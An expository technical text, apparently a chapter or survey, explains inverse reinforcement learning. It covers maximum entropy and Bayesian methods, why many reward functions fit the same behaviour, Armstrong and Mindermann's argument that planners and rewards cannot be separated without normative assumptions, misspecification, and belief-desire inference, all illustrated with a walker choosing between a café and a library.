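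Many reward functions satisfy the inequalities, always including one that is zero everywhere, under which any behaviour is optimal. Ng and Russell choose the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives. As Amin and Singh (2016) describe it in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the rule adds up, over all states, the margin by which the agent's action beats the next best one, subtracts a penalty for large rewards, and selects the reward with the highest score. Linear programming can find this reward, but it is not guaranteed to be the agent's. If someone only slightly prefers the café to the library, the inferred reward will tend to imply a strong preference.

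The method also assumes that the agent is never wasteful. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) drops that assumption to model real drivers, whose routes are noisy and imperfect. Its model gives every complete route a probability, which is proportional to exp(total reward of the route) when the outcome of each action is certain. This form follows from the maximum entropy principle, which is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy from all those that agree with the observed averages. That distribution is the most spread out, so it assumes the least beyond the data.

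Maximum entropy resembles Boltzmann rationality, but the two can give the same route different probabilities. Under the Boltzmann formula, a walker who is heading for the library and rarely wastes a step is equally likely to go north or east at each of the first four corners, so the route that goes four north and then four east has a probability of 1 in 16. Maximum entropy spreads the probability evenly over all seventy shortest routes, so the same route gets 1 in 70. At (0,3), only one of the five remaining shortest routes goes north, so the maximum-entropy walker goes north one time in five, while the Boltzmann walker does so half the time. Four steps north are therefore stronger evidence for the café under maximum entropy, which is the source of the 0.99 in the last section.

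When actions have uncertain outcomes, researchers use a version called maximum causal entropy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write its objective as

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) + α H(π(s_t)) ) ]

The agent maximises its expected discounted reward plus a bonus for varied choices, where H is the entropy of its choice in each state and α sets how much that entropy counts. The observer looks for the reward under which the recorded behaviour is most probable. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) recounts how early methods made this search manageable by writing the reward as a weighted sum of features chosen in advance. For a driver, these might be distance, motorway miles and left turns. With the best-fitting weights, the model's routes contain on average as many miles and left turns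 as the real ones. Ziebart and colleagues could then infer a driver's destination from the first part of a trip, so a learned reward can also serve as the behavioural model for goal recognition.

Bayesian IRL applies Bayes' rule to reward functions instead of goals:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(R) × Π P(a_t | s_t, R)

Bayesian inference assigns each candidate reward a probability proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of each observed action under that reward. Skalse and Abate cite a 2007 paper by Ramachandran and Amir as an example of this approach with Boltzmann rationality as the behavioural model. Suppose an observer initially thinks that someone walking to a café is equally likely to want coffee or company. If both rewards give every trip the same probability, the odds will still be equal after a thousand trips. The full set of probabilities shows this uncertainty,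 but users often report only the best-fitting reward, which hides it.

### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Amin and Singh distinguish two reasons why behaviour does not uniquely determine the reward. One is representational, in that multiplying every state's reward by a positive number, or adding the same amount to all of them, changes only the units. An agent with rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) for four states will act exactly like one with (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1) in any environment, so being unable to tell them apart does no harm. This holds for agents whose activity never ends, but not for trips that stop on arrival. If a walker loses 1 point per step, adding 2 points to every step would make each one gain 1 point, and the walker would never want to arrive.

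The other reason is experimental. Two rewards may differ in ways that matter in some environments but produce the same behaviour in the one observed. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest way to a square marked x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, is mildly rewarding too, and the agent passes through it whenever that doesn't lengthen the route. The agent takes the same routes in both cases. The difference between coffee and company is another example of this problem.

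A subtler way to change a reward without changing behaviour is potential shaping. Give every state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), its potential, and let

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the state the action leads to. The agent receives a state's potential on entering and pays it back on leaving, so over a whole route only the potentials at the two ends are left, and the choice of route makes no difference to those. Suppose the walker loses 1 for each step and gains 10 at the café, without discounting. Let Φ be minus the number of steps still to go. Under the new reward, a step towards the café costs nothing and a step away from it costs 2. The direct route used to earn 4 and now earns 10. A route with one step in the wrong direction used to earn 2 and now earns 8. Both rewards prefer the direct route by the same margin, yet they describe different people. One finds walking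 tiring, and the other walks happily but hates going the wrong way.

Skalse and Abate credit the formula to Ng and colleagues, who proved in 1999 that shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged however the environment works. Skalse and Abate add another transformation, S′-redistribution, which is any change to the reward that preserves the expected reward of each action in each state. Suppose the café's coffee machine works on half of all days and the walker can't tell in advance. A walker who values coffee at 20 and a walker who values sitting in the café at 10, coffee or not, both expect 10 from the visit. They behave identically until the owner scraps the machine. The transformation can also assign any reward to an impossible outcome. Coffee at the library is currently impossible, so the walker's choices can't reveal how much they value it.

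Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions produce the same Boltzmann-rational behaviour if and only if shaping and redistribution can turn one into the other. The same is true for agents that maximise causal entropy. Such agents reveal how strongly they prefer one action to another, because they make worse mistakes less often. The first section's café-goer, with β = 1, was about 7.4 times as likely to start north as in any other given direction. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 2, the number of steps that a wrong start wastes.

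Perfectly rational agents reveal much less. A walker who never errs would go to the café if it were worth 7, and would do exactly the same if it were worth 700. Skalse and Abate describe the full set of possibilities as follows. Pick any number ψ(s) for the value of being in each state. Any reward R₂ then fits the behaviour as long as

E[ R₂(s, a, S′) + γψ(S′) ] ≤ ψ(s)

with equality for the actions that the agent treats as best and for no others. S′ is the next state, which may be uncertain. The rewards of the best actions have to balance, but those of the other actions can fall short by any amount.

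An agent's mistakes therefore help the observer, provided that the observer is right about how the agent makes them, which the next section covers. These theorems also assume that the observer knows the agent's full policy, including what it would do on squares it never visits. A real observer sees only a finite number of trips. If the walker always starts from home, the library could be worth anything up to C + 2, and the observer needed a trip from (4,2) to find a lower limit.

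*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that a good fit may mean little. In the maximum-entropy model, the log-probability of each action is a reward that always fits the agent's behaviour perfectly. For the café-goer at (0,0), this reward is −0.34 for going north and −2.34 for any other direction. It only relabels a record of what the café-goer does, so it contains no more information than behaviour cloning about what they would do if the coffee moved.

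### When the ambiguity matters

The ambiguity does little harm while circumstances stay the same. Skalse and Abate show that any reward that fits a Boltzmann-rational or causal-entropy agent will rank all possible policies in that environment correctly. This also holds for the relabelled record above. If the agent is perfectly rational, the observer can be sure of identifying the best policies, but usually not of ranking the others. Identifying the best policies is enough for someone who wants a machine to do a job as well as a human expert. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) proved that its algorithm would perform nearly as well as the expert by the expert's own standards, even if it never found the expert's reward function.

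The guarantee no longer holds when the environment changes. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how badly an agent could do by one reward's standards if it pursued the other. They consider an observer who learns a reward in one environment and uses it in another where actions have different effects. Whatever behaviour the observer saw, some of the rewards that fit it are at a distance of 1 from each other in the new environment, even if the effects differ only slightly and in only one state.

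Their example is a slippery grid. An agent that tries to go right is equally likely to move directly right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, and the other directions work similarly. One agent earns 1 for any move to the right and loses 1 for any move to the left. Another loses 1 for moving directly right and earns 2 for moving diagonally right, but earns 1 for moving directly left and loses 2 for moving diagonally left. Trying to go right is worth 1 on average to both agents, so they behave alike. Once the ground dries and every move goes where the agent intends, the first agent goes right and the second goes left.

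Predictions from an inferred reward function can fail just as badly when the agent starts to care more or less about the future. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 can go straight home or stop at a shop on the way. Its reward function might give 1 at the shop and nothing afterwards, or 91 at the shop and −100 on the next step, which is also worth 1 (91 − 90). Both reward functions predict that the agent will visit the shop. If the discount factor rises to 0.95, the visit is still worth 1 under the first but −4 (91 − 95) under the second.

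These are worst cases. Hardly anyone likes diagonal moves to the right but dislikes straight ones, and Skalse and Abate accept that an observer who can assume a simple reward has fewer candidates to tell apart. A preference for simple rewards would resolve the slippery-grid example, but it wouldn't distinguish a taste for coffee from a taste for company, because the two are equally simple. The theorems therefore show that an observer who expects a learned reward to work in a new situation needs a reason beyond its fit to past behaviour, but not that learned rewards usually fail there.

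### Watching in more than one place

The most direct reason would be that the observer has already seen the circumstances change. A single day when the library serves coffee would separate the two explanations of the walker's habit. Amin and Singh change the circumstances in their maze by moving its walls. In one new layout, the agent's route shows that y is rewarding after all. In another, the agent chooses y when it is at most four steps away and x is at least eleven steps away, so the observer learns something about their relative value.

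They also work out what an observer could learn with complete control over where each action leads. The procedure has two stages:

1. Pair up the states and let the agent choose in each pair between staying and switching. The preferred states go through to the next round, as in a knockout tournament, until the best one is left. A similar tournament finds the worst.
2. For each remaining state, let the agent choose between staying there and taking a gamble between the best state and the worst. Adjust the odds of the gamble after each answer to home in on the point where the agent is indifferent. That point gives the state's value on a scale from worst to best.

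Each experiment tests the agent's choices in many states at once, so the number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision. For 100 states and an accuracy of one per cent, about twenty experiments would be enough. The experiments do not reveal the reward function's units or rule out the possibility that the agent is indifferent to everything and is choosing at random.

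Amin and Singh concede that nobody has such control over an agent's world. In their simulations, the observer could only build walls on a 10-by-10 grid, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. Even the best of many attempts to infer these values from a single maze was off by more than 5 on at least one square. When the observer can watch the agent in several mazes, they propose choosing each maze to rule out as many candidate reward functions as possible, assuming the agent responds in the least helpful way. They prove that this method needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible plan.

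In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study an observer with a fixed set of environments and a limited supply of demonstrations. A robotics laboratory, for instance, can easily change the weight or friction of an object, but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. Under their method, the observer first goes through all the environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then requests demonstrations wherever they would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain and that matter for behaviour in the set. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than others to learn a reward that transferred equally well. They also prove that the loss from relying on the learned reward shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. In environments outside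 the set, however, some error may remain no matter how long the observer continues.

The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the observer knows how noisy the expert is. The first assumption is harder to meet when studying people. If the observer's only features are "at the café" and "at the library", no choice of environment will show whether someone goes to the café for coffee or for company. Someone must first think to include coffee and company as separate features.

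### Watching more than one agent

Observers who can't change the environment may be able to find several agents who want the same things in different circumstances. Rolland and colleagues explain when observing such agents is enough to identify their reward, if the agents maximise entropy. With one agent's policy, the observer can still choose any value for each state. A second agent adds another unknown value for each state, but both sets of values must give the same reward. Let T_a¹ and T_a² be the tables of transition probabilities for action a in the two environments, and let γ₁ and γ₂ be the two discount factors. The observer writes the matrices I − γ₁T_a¹ and I − γ₂T_a² side by side and stacks the results for all the actions. The reward is identifiable, up to an added constant, if and only if the rank of the stack is 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. The rank is the number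 of independent equations the observer has for the 2|S| unknown values, so at this rank only the constant is undetermined.

The agents can even share an environment if one is more patient than the other and different actions lead to sufficiently different places. But if part of the environment, such as the weather, changes regardless of what anyone does, no number of agents is enough. A person may love or hate rain but can't make it rain, so no choice reveals the feeling. This often doesn't matter for prediction, because a feeling that never affects a choice isn't needed to predict one. It starts to matter if the person gets the chance to move to a wetter city. Rolland and colleagues give a weaker condition, under which a reward learned from two agents yields the right policy in a particular third environment even though the observer can't determine the reward completely.

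Pooling behaviour from several agents requires them to have the same reward function. That is plausible for copies of a program, but much less so for two people who visit the same café. If one comes for the coffee and the other for the company, an observer who pools their behaviour will be trying to infer a reward function that neither of them has.

Economists often assume that some reference action, such as doing nothing, has a reward of zero in every state, which is enough to single out one reward function in the maximum-entropy model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* extends the idea to other reference points, such as a known average reward in each state. Such an assumption is reasonable if the observer has independent evidence for it, such as records of how patients fared under standard care. Without that evidence, the observer still gets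 a single reward function, but has no more reason to believe it than the others that fit the same choices.

### Keeping all the rewards that fit

An observer can also keep every reward function that is consistent with the observed behaviour, instead of choosing one. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, call this collection the feasible reward set. Their method allows for several imperfect agents. For each agent, the observer sets a limit ε on how far the agent's behaviour can fall short of the best possible. The feasible set contains the reward functions under which every agent stays within its limit.

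For the walker, two trips put the library's value between C − 6 and C + 2. If the observer allows each trip to fall short of the best by up to 1, the range widens to between C − 7 and C + 3. Further trips can narrow the range but never widen it. Kim and colleagues show that observing a new agent is certain to shrink the set of possible reward functions if the agent does enough things that earlier agents never did and its declared limit on how far it falls short of the best is small enough. They also show that a group of mediocre agents can reveal what an excellent one would do if their shortcomings differ in the right ways. Maximum-entropy methods can go wrong on the same data because they tend to assign high rewards to whatever the agents do often, including their common mistakes.

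The limits have to be true, however, because if the observer overestimates how good an agent is, the real reward may drop out of the set, and no later data will bring it back. The set also always contains the reward that values everything equally, so Kim and colleagues need additional restrictions to exclude it. Behaviour from one environment can't rule out rewards that differ only in another.

Even so, the set of rewards that fit the past choices is useful for prediction, because the observer can check whether they all make the same prediction. If the observer has ruled out indifference and only a reward for coffee and a reward for company remain, both predict that the agent will go to the café today. When the coffee moves to the library, their predictions differ, and the observer learns that past trips don't show where the agent will go. An observer who had kept only the coffee reward would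 have predicted the library without seeing any reason for doubt.

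## Separating what an agent wants from how it reasons and what it believes

The methods in the last section take a behavioural model as given and work back to a reward function, so the reward they find depends on the model. If the walker goes to the café every day, an observer who assumes the walker plans well will conclude that they want something there, while one who assumes the walker is hopeless at planning might conclude that they want the library and keep going the wrong way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that inferring the model and the reward together from the same behaviour can't solve this problem without extra assumptions.

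### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann call the behavioural model a planner and write it as a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy π. The planner covers everything between wanting and acting, including planning skill, biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. A pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The one-line proof uses the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. The walker may love coffee, hate it or care only about the phases of the moon, and in each case some planner leads to the café.

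Armstrong and Mindermann construct three pairs that fit any policy at all, and call them degenerate.

| Planner | Reward function | What it means for the walker |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns the observed policy for every reward | 0 everywhere | The walker wants nothing and goes to the café out of blind habit |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the policy does in each state, 0 for anything else | The walker enjoys each step north for its own sake and never thinks ahead to the café |
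| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the policy does in each state, 0 for anything else | The walker hates each step north and always does what they hate most |

The greedy pair resembles the relabelled record in the last section, where the reward for an action was the logarithm of its probability.

These explanations look silly, but a more worrying one comes from reversing the sign of both parts of any sensible pair. If the sensible account is a good planner who gains 10 from coffee and loses 1 per step, the reversed account is someone who loses 10 from coffee, gains 1 per step and plans carefully for the lowest possible total. Both go straight to the café, but someone who wanted to help the walker would bring coffee if the sensible account were true and keep it away if the reversed one were.

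Watching the agent in more environments helped in the last section, but it doesn't help here. If the coffee moves to the library and the walker follows it, the reversed walker goes there too.

### What a perfect predictor still does not know

Armstrong and Mindermann give their observer the agent's entire policy and full knowledge of the environment. The observer knows what the walker will do on every square, so it would learn nothing more by watching. All the compatible pairs return the same policy and therefore make the same predictions. The theorem limits what an observer can know about what the agent wants, but not how well it can predict what the agent will do under the observed policy.

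Observers see an agent in only some situations and need an explanation of its behaviour to predict what it will do in others. For example, if a fence blocks a walker's usual route, an observer who thinks the walker plans well will expect a detour, while one who thinks the walker acts from blind habit won't. The walker's next trip will show who was right. More observations correct mistaken predictions, but they never rule out the reversed pair, in which the agent has the opposite goals and always chooses what serves them worst, because that pair predicts the same behaviour.

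The ambiguity matters to anyone who acts on the agent's behalf. Suppose a robot serves the walker. Its regret is the best total reward it could have earned by the walker's standards, minus what it did earn. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues, which holds for every policy π that the robot might follow:

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

A robot can't work out a walker's reward function just by watching the walker, because every reward function fits the walker's behaviour under some planner (a way of turning a reward function into actions). Whatever the robot does, there is a reward function under which its regret, the amount by which it falls short of the best achievable reward, is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. The robot can't rule out that reward function by watching the walker.

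The factor of one half comes from reversing the sign of the reward. Suppose the worst possible regret is M, and some policy has this regret under the reward R. The better a policy does under R, the worse it does under −R, and its regrets under the two rewards add up to at least M, so one of them must be at least M/2. For example, suppose the robot can either bring a coffee or not, and the walker values the coffee at either 1 or −1. The wrong choice has a regret of 1. The robot can limit its expected regret to ½ in either case by tossing a coin, and without further assumptions it can't guarantee anything better.

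Armstrong and Mindermann mention advertising as an everyday example of the problem. A program shows people manipulative advertisements, detects that they buy the product and infers that they like it. The purchases are equally consistent with the advertisements having overridden what people wanted.

### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Scientists often have several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. The degenerate pairs look like the kind of contrived theory that this preference should eliminate. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it won't. They measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. Their argument has four steps:

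1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can obtain the policy by applying the planner to the reward, which takes very little extra code. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy.
2. Anyone who has the policy can build each degenerate pair with very little extra code. The greedy pair needs only a rule that gives 1 for whatever the policy does, and another that picks the action with the highest reward.
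3. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as a compatible pair can be.
4. Reversing the signs of a planner and a reward also takes very little code, so the reverse of a sensible pair is about as simple as the original.

A degenerate pair can be described almost as briefly as "wants coffee and plans well", because the description doesn't have to list a move for every square. The shortest program for the walker's policy may well be one that works out what a good planner who wanted coffee would do. To describe the greedy pair, we then only need to add that the walker enjoys doing whatever this program outputs.

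Armstrong and Mindermann also think that the sensible pair for a human is *more* complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how irrational the person is in every situation. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to include how large this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy doesn't contain the answers, since people who know the same behaviour disagree about which parts of it are irrational. This last claim is a conjecture supported only by examples.

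The four steps are not fully formal either, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. A language could represent the sensible pair with the single character "0" and every other pair with thousands of characters. Changing the language changes every complexity by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be as large as you like. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which the operations they use add no more than some small constant c to the complexity of a pair. They leave how small c must be to intuition, and what makes a language reasonable is an old open problem.

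The size of c matters because, under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a pair's probability. A pair that is 20 bits longer starts out about a million times less likely, so the prior could strongly favour one of two pairs that count as comparably simple. The argument shows that if the sensible pair wins, this may be an accident of the language. It doesn't show that the degenerate pair always wins. The reversed pair is the hardest to rule out, since a program that searches for the lowest total needs no more code than one that searches for the highest.

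Other measures of simplicity do no better. Armstrong and Mindermann consider counting a program's running time as well as its length, and find that degenerate pairs still score well. Limiting only the complexity of the reward, or only that of the planner, fails because some degenerate pairs have a trivial reward and others a trivial planner. Requiring the two to be equally complex would exclude all three pairs in the table, but a degenerate pair could still meet this requirement by using the indifferent planner in some states and the greedy one in the rest.

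### How wrong a behavioural model can be

Most observers assume a model of the agent, such as Boltzmann rationality, and hope that it is close enough. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out when it is. Let f be the observer's assumed model and g the way the agent actually turns rewards into behaviour. If the agent's true reward is R\*, the observer sees the policy g(R\*) and infers a reward R_h for which f(R_h) = g(R\*). The model is misspecified if f and g differ.

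The observer would like R_h to rank all policies in the same order as R\* does. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards do this if and only if some combination of potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number turns one into the other. Assume that f would lead to a correct ranking if it were the true model. The observer is then safe with the wrong model if and only if

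g = f ∘ t

for some change t to the rewards that preserves the ranking. The symbol ∘ means that t is applied to the reward first, and f to the result. In other words, the agent has to behave exactly as the assumed model would with an equivalent reward.

A wrong value of β passes this test. Under Boltzmann rationality, doubling β has the same effect on behaviour as doubling every reward. Suppose the true β is 2, a coffee is worth 10 and a step costs 1, but the observer assumes that β is 1. The observer will infer that a coffee is worth 20 and a step costs 2, and will still compare any two policies correctly. The goal recognisers described earlier fix the cost of a step in advance, so they cannot rescale the rewards to compensate, and a wrong β distorts their probabilities.

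Mistakes about discounting, or about what actions lead to, can be far more damaging. Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. In their longer paper, they single out small mistakes about the discount factor and the transition probabilities.

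The café's unreliable coffee machine shows how this can happen. The observer can tell from the walker's behaviour that a visit is worth 10 on average, and believes the machine works on 50 per cent of days. One reward function that fits gives 1,020 for a visit with coffee and −1,000 for a visit without, since half of each adds up to 10. But the machine actually works on 49 per cent of days, so under this reward function a visit is worth −10.2 on average, and a walker who had it would stay at home.

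The discount factor causes a similar problem. Potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged only if it uses the agent's own discount factor. If the observer assumes γ₁ but the true factor is γ₂, shaping adds a remainder of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′), which does affect behaviour. A large enough potential Φ can make this remainder arbitrarily large, even when the two factors are very close.

Both examples depend on enormous rewards that almost cancel out. An observer who considers only modest rewards might infer that a visit is worth 20 with coffee and nothing without it. The mistake about the machine then changes the value of a visit only from 10 to 9.8. So a small error in the model is mainly dangerous to an observer who has no other information about the size of the rewards.

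There is some evidence that better models lead to better inferences. Chan, Critch and Dragan tested many models of biased behaviour in *Human irrationality* (2021). According to Skalse and Abate, they found that the wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrink as the model improves. But the observer may not notice that the model is wrong. As the last section explained, the maximum-entropy model can fit almost any behaviour perfectly, so a good fit is no evidence that the agent reasons that way.

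### When a false belief looks like a desire

Beliefs are the part of the planner that most often misleads observers in ordinary life. Suppose the café closed for good last week and the walker goes there anyway. The walker may not have heard about the closure, but an observer who assumes otherwise has to find another reason for the trip, such as meeting friends on the bench outside.

A difference in belief can also exactly offset a difference in desire. Someone who is certain of getting a coffee at a café and values it at 10 has the same expected value for the visit as someone who thinks the chance is one in two and values the coffee at 20. They will behave alike as long as their beliefs stay the same.

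The remedy is to infer beliefs and desires together, as Chris Baker, Julian Jara-Ettinger, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum did in a 2017 model of how people attribute mental states to others. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of methods from economics and machine learning, describes the framework. It treats the agent as a planner who can't see the whole situation and acts on beliefs that may be false. The observer works out what an agent with each combination of beliefs and desires would do, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each combination is, given what the agent actually did.

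Suppose that, before the trip, the observer thinks coffee and company are equally likely motives and gives a 30 per cent chance that the walker believes the café is open. Someone who wants company goes to the bench with probability 0.9 whatever they believe. Someone who wants coffee goes with probability 0.9 if they think the café is open and 0.1 if they know it is closed. After reading a notice at the door about the closure, someone who wants coffee turns back at once with probability 0.9, and someone who wants company does so with probability 0.1.

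| What the walker has done | Probability of wanting coffee, if the observer assumes the walker knew | Probability of wanting coffee, from joint inference | Probability that the walker thought the café was open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Walked to the café | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Read the notice and turned back | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

From the walk alone, both observers favour company as the goal, though the one using joint inference is less sure because it allows for a mistake. Turning back is much more informative because it shows how the walker reacts to news. The joint-inference observer can now see that a walker who wanted coffee and hadn't heard about the closure would both set out and turn back. So moments when an agent learns something are especially useful for separating its beliefs from its desires, but only if the observer knows what the agent learned.

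This calculation assumes that the walker plans sensibly given what they believe. If we also don't know how the walker plans, Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies again. Someone who hates coffee, knows that the café is closed and plans badly in a particular way would have made the same trip.

### What economists assume

Economists have worked on the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice, mainly to predict how people would respond to untried policies. In one study that Rawat and Rust describe, researchers estimated Danish car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the country's high tax on new cars, then computed how they would behave under other tax rates.

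In the economists' model, an agent who takes action a in state s receives r(s, a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a passing influence on the choice that the agent can see and the observer can't. If these influences are independent and follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities have the same exponential form as in maximum causal entropy IRL. Suppose someone who usually walks north to the café starts out east one morning. An observer who uses Boltzmann rationality will call this a slip, but an economist will say that the walker had a good reason the observer couldn't see, such as a friend across the street. Since the two accounts can give identical probabilities, a record of choices can't show whether the walker ever makes mistakes.

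The observer wants to know the agent's rewards, its beliefs about where each action leads, and its discount factor. With |S| states and |A| actions, Rawat and Rust count 1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A| unknowns, but the choice probabilities supply only |S|(|A| − 1) numbers. On a grid of 100 squares with four moves, that is 40,301 unknowns and 300 numbers, so some of the unknowns have to come from a source other than the choices.

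| To infer | What the observer needs |
|---|---|
| Rewards | The agent's beliefs and discount factor, plus either a formula for the reward with few unknowns or the reward of one action in every state |
| Beliefs | The reward function, plus limits on the form that the beliefs can take |
| Discount factor | Beliefs that match the true probabilities, plus restrictions on the rewards |

Observers usually supply the beliefs by assuming rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. The observer can then estimate the beliefs from what actually happened. Rational expectations would be a poor assumption about someone walking to a closed café that they think is open. Rawat and Rust point out that some newer IRL methods also rely on this assumption, even though they never estimate the probabilities explicitly, because they learn from the outcomes that actually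 followed each action.

Sometimes the observer knows the reward and can infer the beliefs instead. Anderson, Rosen, Rust and Wong did this for professional tennis players, assuming that a server gains 1 for winning the game and nothing for losing it. They used where each player aimed serves to infer what that player believed about the chances of winning with each kind of serve. They attribute the players' poor choices to distorted beliefs.

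Winning is a plausible goal for a professional, so an observer could hardly hope for a better case. But the conclusion also depends on players choosing well given their beliefs. A player with accurate beliefs who reasons badly under pressure might serve in the same way. Rawat and Rust acknowledge that little work has examined whether poor choices come from an inability to optimise or from irrational beliefs.

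### Modelling and learning biases

One approach is to include known biases in the behavioural model. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman model agents with false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting of the future, which can make preferences reverse as a reward gets closer.

Suppose a doughnut shop is three steps from home and a café is three steps further on. A doughnut is worth 6, lunch at the café is worth 12, and the agent divides the value of anything d steps away by 1 + d. At home, the discounted values are 6/4 = 1.5 for the doughnut and 12/7 ≈ 1.7 for lunch, so the agent sets out for lunch. At the door of the doughnut shop, they are 6 for the doughnut and 12/4 = 3 for lunch, so the agent goes in.

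Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman call this agent naive because it doesn't foresee its own change of mind. A sophisticated agent foresees it and might take a longer street to avoid passing the shop. An observer who assumes ordinary discounting will wrongly conclude that the naive agent prefers doughnuts and that the sophisticated one enjoys the longer street. An observer who also considers hyperbolic discounting can infer the bias and the preferences together.

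An observer who understands an agent's bias can even use it to learn preferences that rational behaviour would hide. *Human irrationality* gives an example of an agent near a hole, with a reward on either side of it. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer learns nothing about the rewards from its choice. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

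The drawback is that somebody has to think of each bias first. Armstrong and Mindermann mention hundreds, and many of them probably interact. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra, Abbeel and Dragan, 2019) examines whether a program could learn people's biases from data instead. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues learned the behavioural model and the reward in two separate steps and concluded that the approach has significant practical difficulties.

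To learn what people want from their behaviour, a program needs some assumption about how they plan. Armstrong and Mindermann mention work that made two assumptions, that people's planning is close to noisily rational and that the program can learn the planner from supervised examples, in which the reward is known. An observer could, for instance, pay people to get through mazes, so that their goal is obvious, and study how they plan. The results apply elsewhere only if people plan the same way there, which is doubtful for decisions that involve temptation or fear.

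### Assumptions about what people are like

People constantly judge what others want and where they are being irrational, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and that they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One example might be that people seldom work hard to bring about what they hate, which would rule out the reversed walker.

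They see this as a case of David Hume's principle that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. The comparison fits a robot that has to decide which of a person's choices to respect and which to treat as mistakes, but it fits less well if the observer only wants to explain why someone acted. Whether the walker expected to find the café open is a question of fact, even if it can't be answered from a record of footsteps.

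Shared assumptions don't resolve every case, because people don't agree on all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite studies in which people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. An observer can safely assume that the walker isn't trying to be miserable, but will find less agreement on whether someone who buys a lottery ticket is making a mistake.

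### Evidence besides choices

The observer would probably learn more by asking the walker why they go to the café than by watching them for a year. But an answer is also behaviour. If the policy includes what people say, an observer who can predict it perfectly already knows what the walker would answer and still can't derive what the walker wants. The answer is evidence about wants only if we assume that people know what they want and report it honestly.

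That assumption is reasonable for coffee and company. It is weaker for people's deeper values. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions, and that they tend to overlook their own biases. People also fail to act on many of the intentions they sincerely report, as a later section describes.

Looking at how the agent makes its decisions may help more. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is very unlikely, but he has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. Either goal would explain the call,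 even though the two are exact opposites in this situation.

If Alice were a program, an observer could tell the two versions of her apart by reading the code. One would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was *below* one half. This works as long as the variable called "chance of winning" really stands for that. With a human Alice, the observer would have to work out which brain activity stands for what, without any labels.

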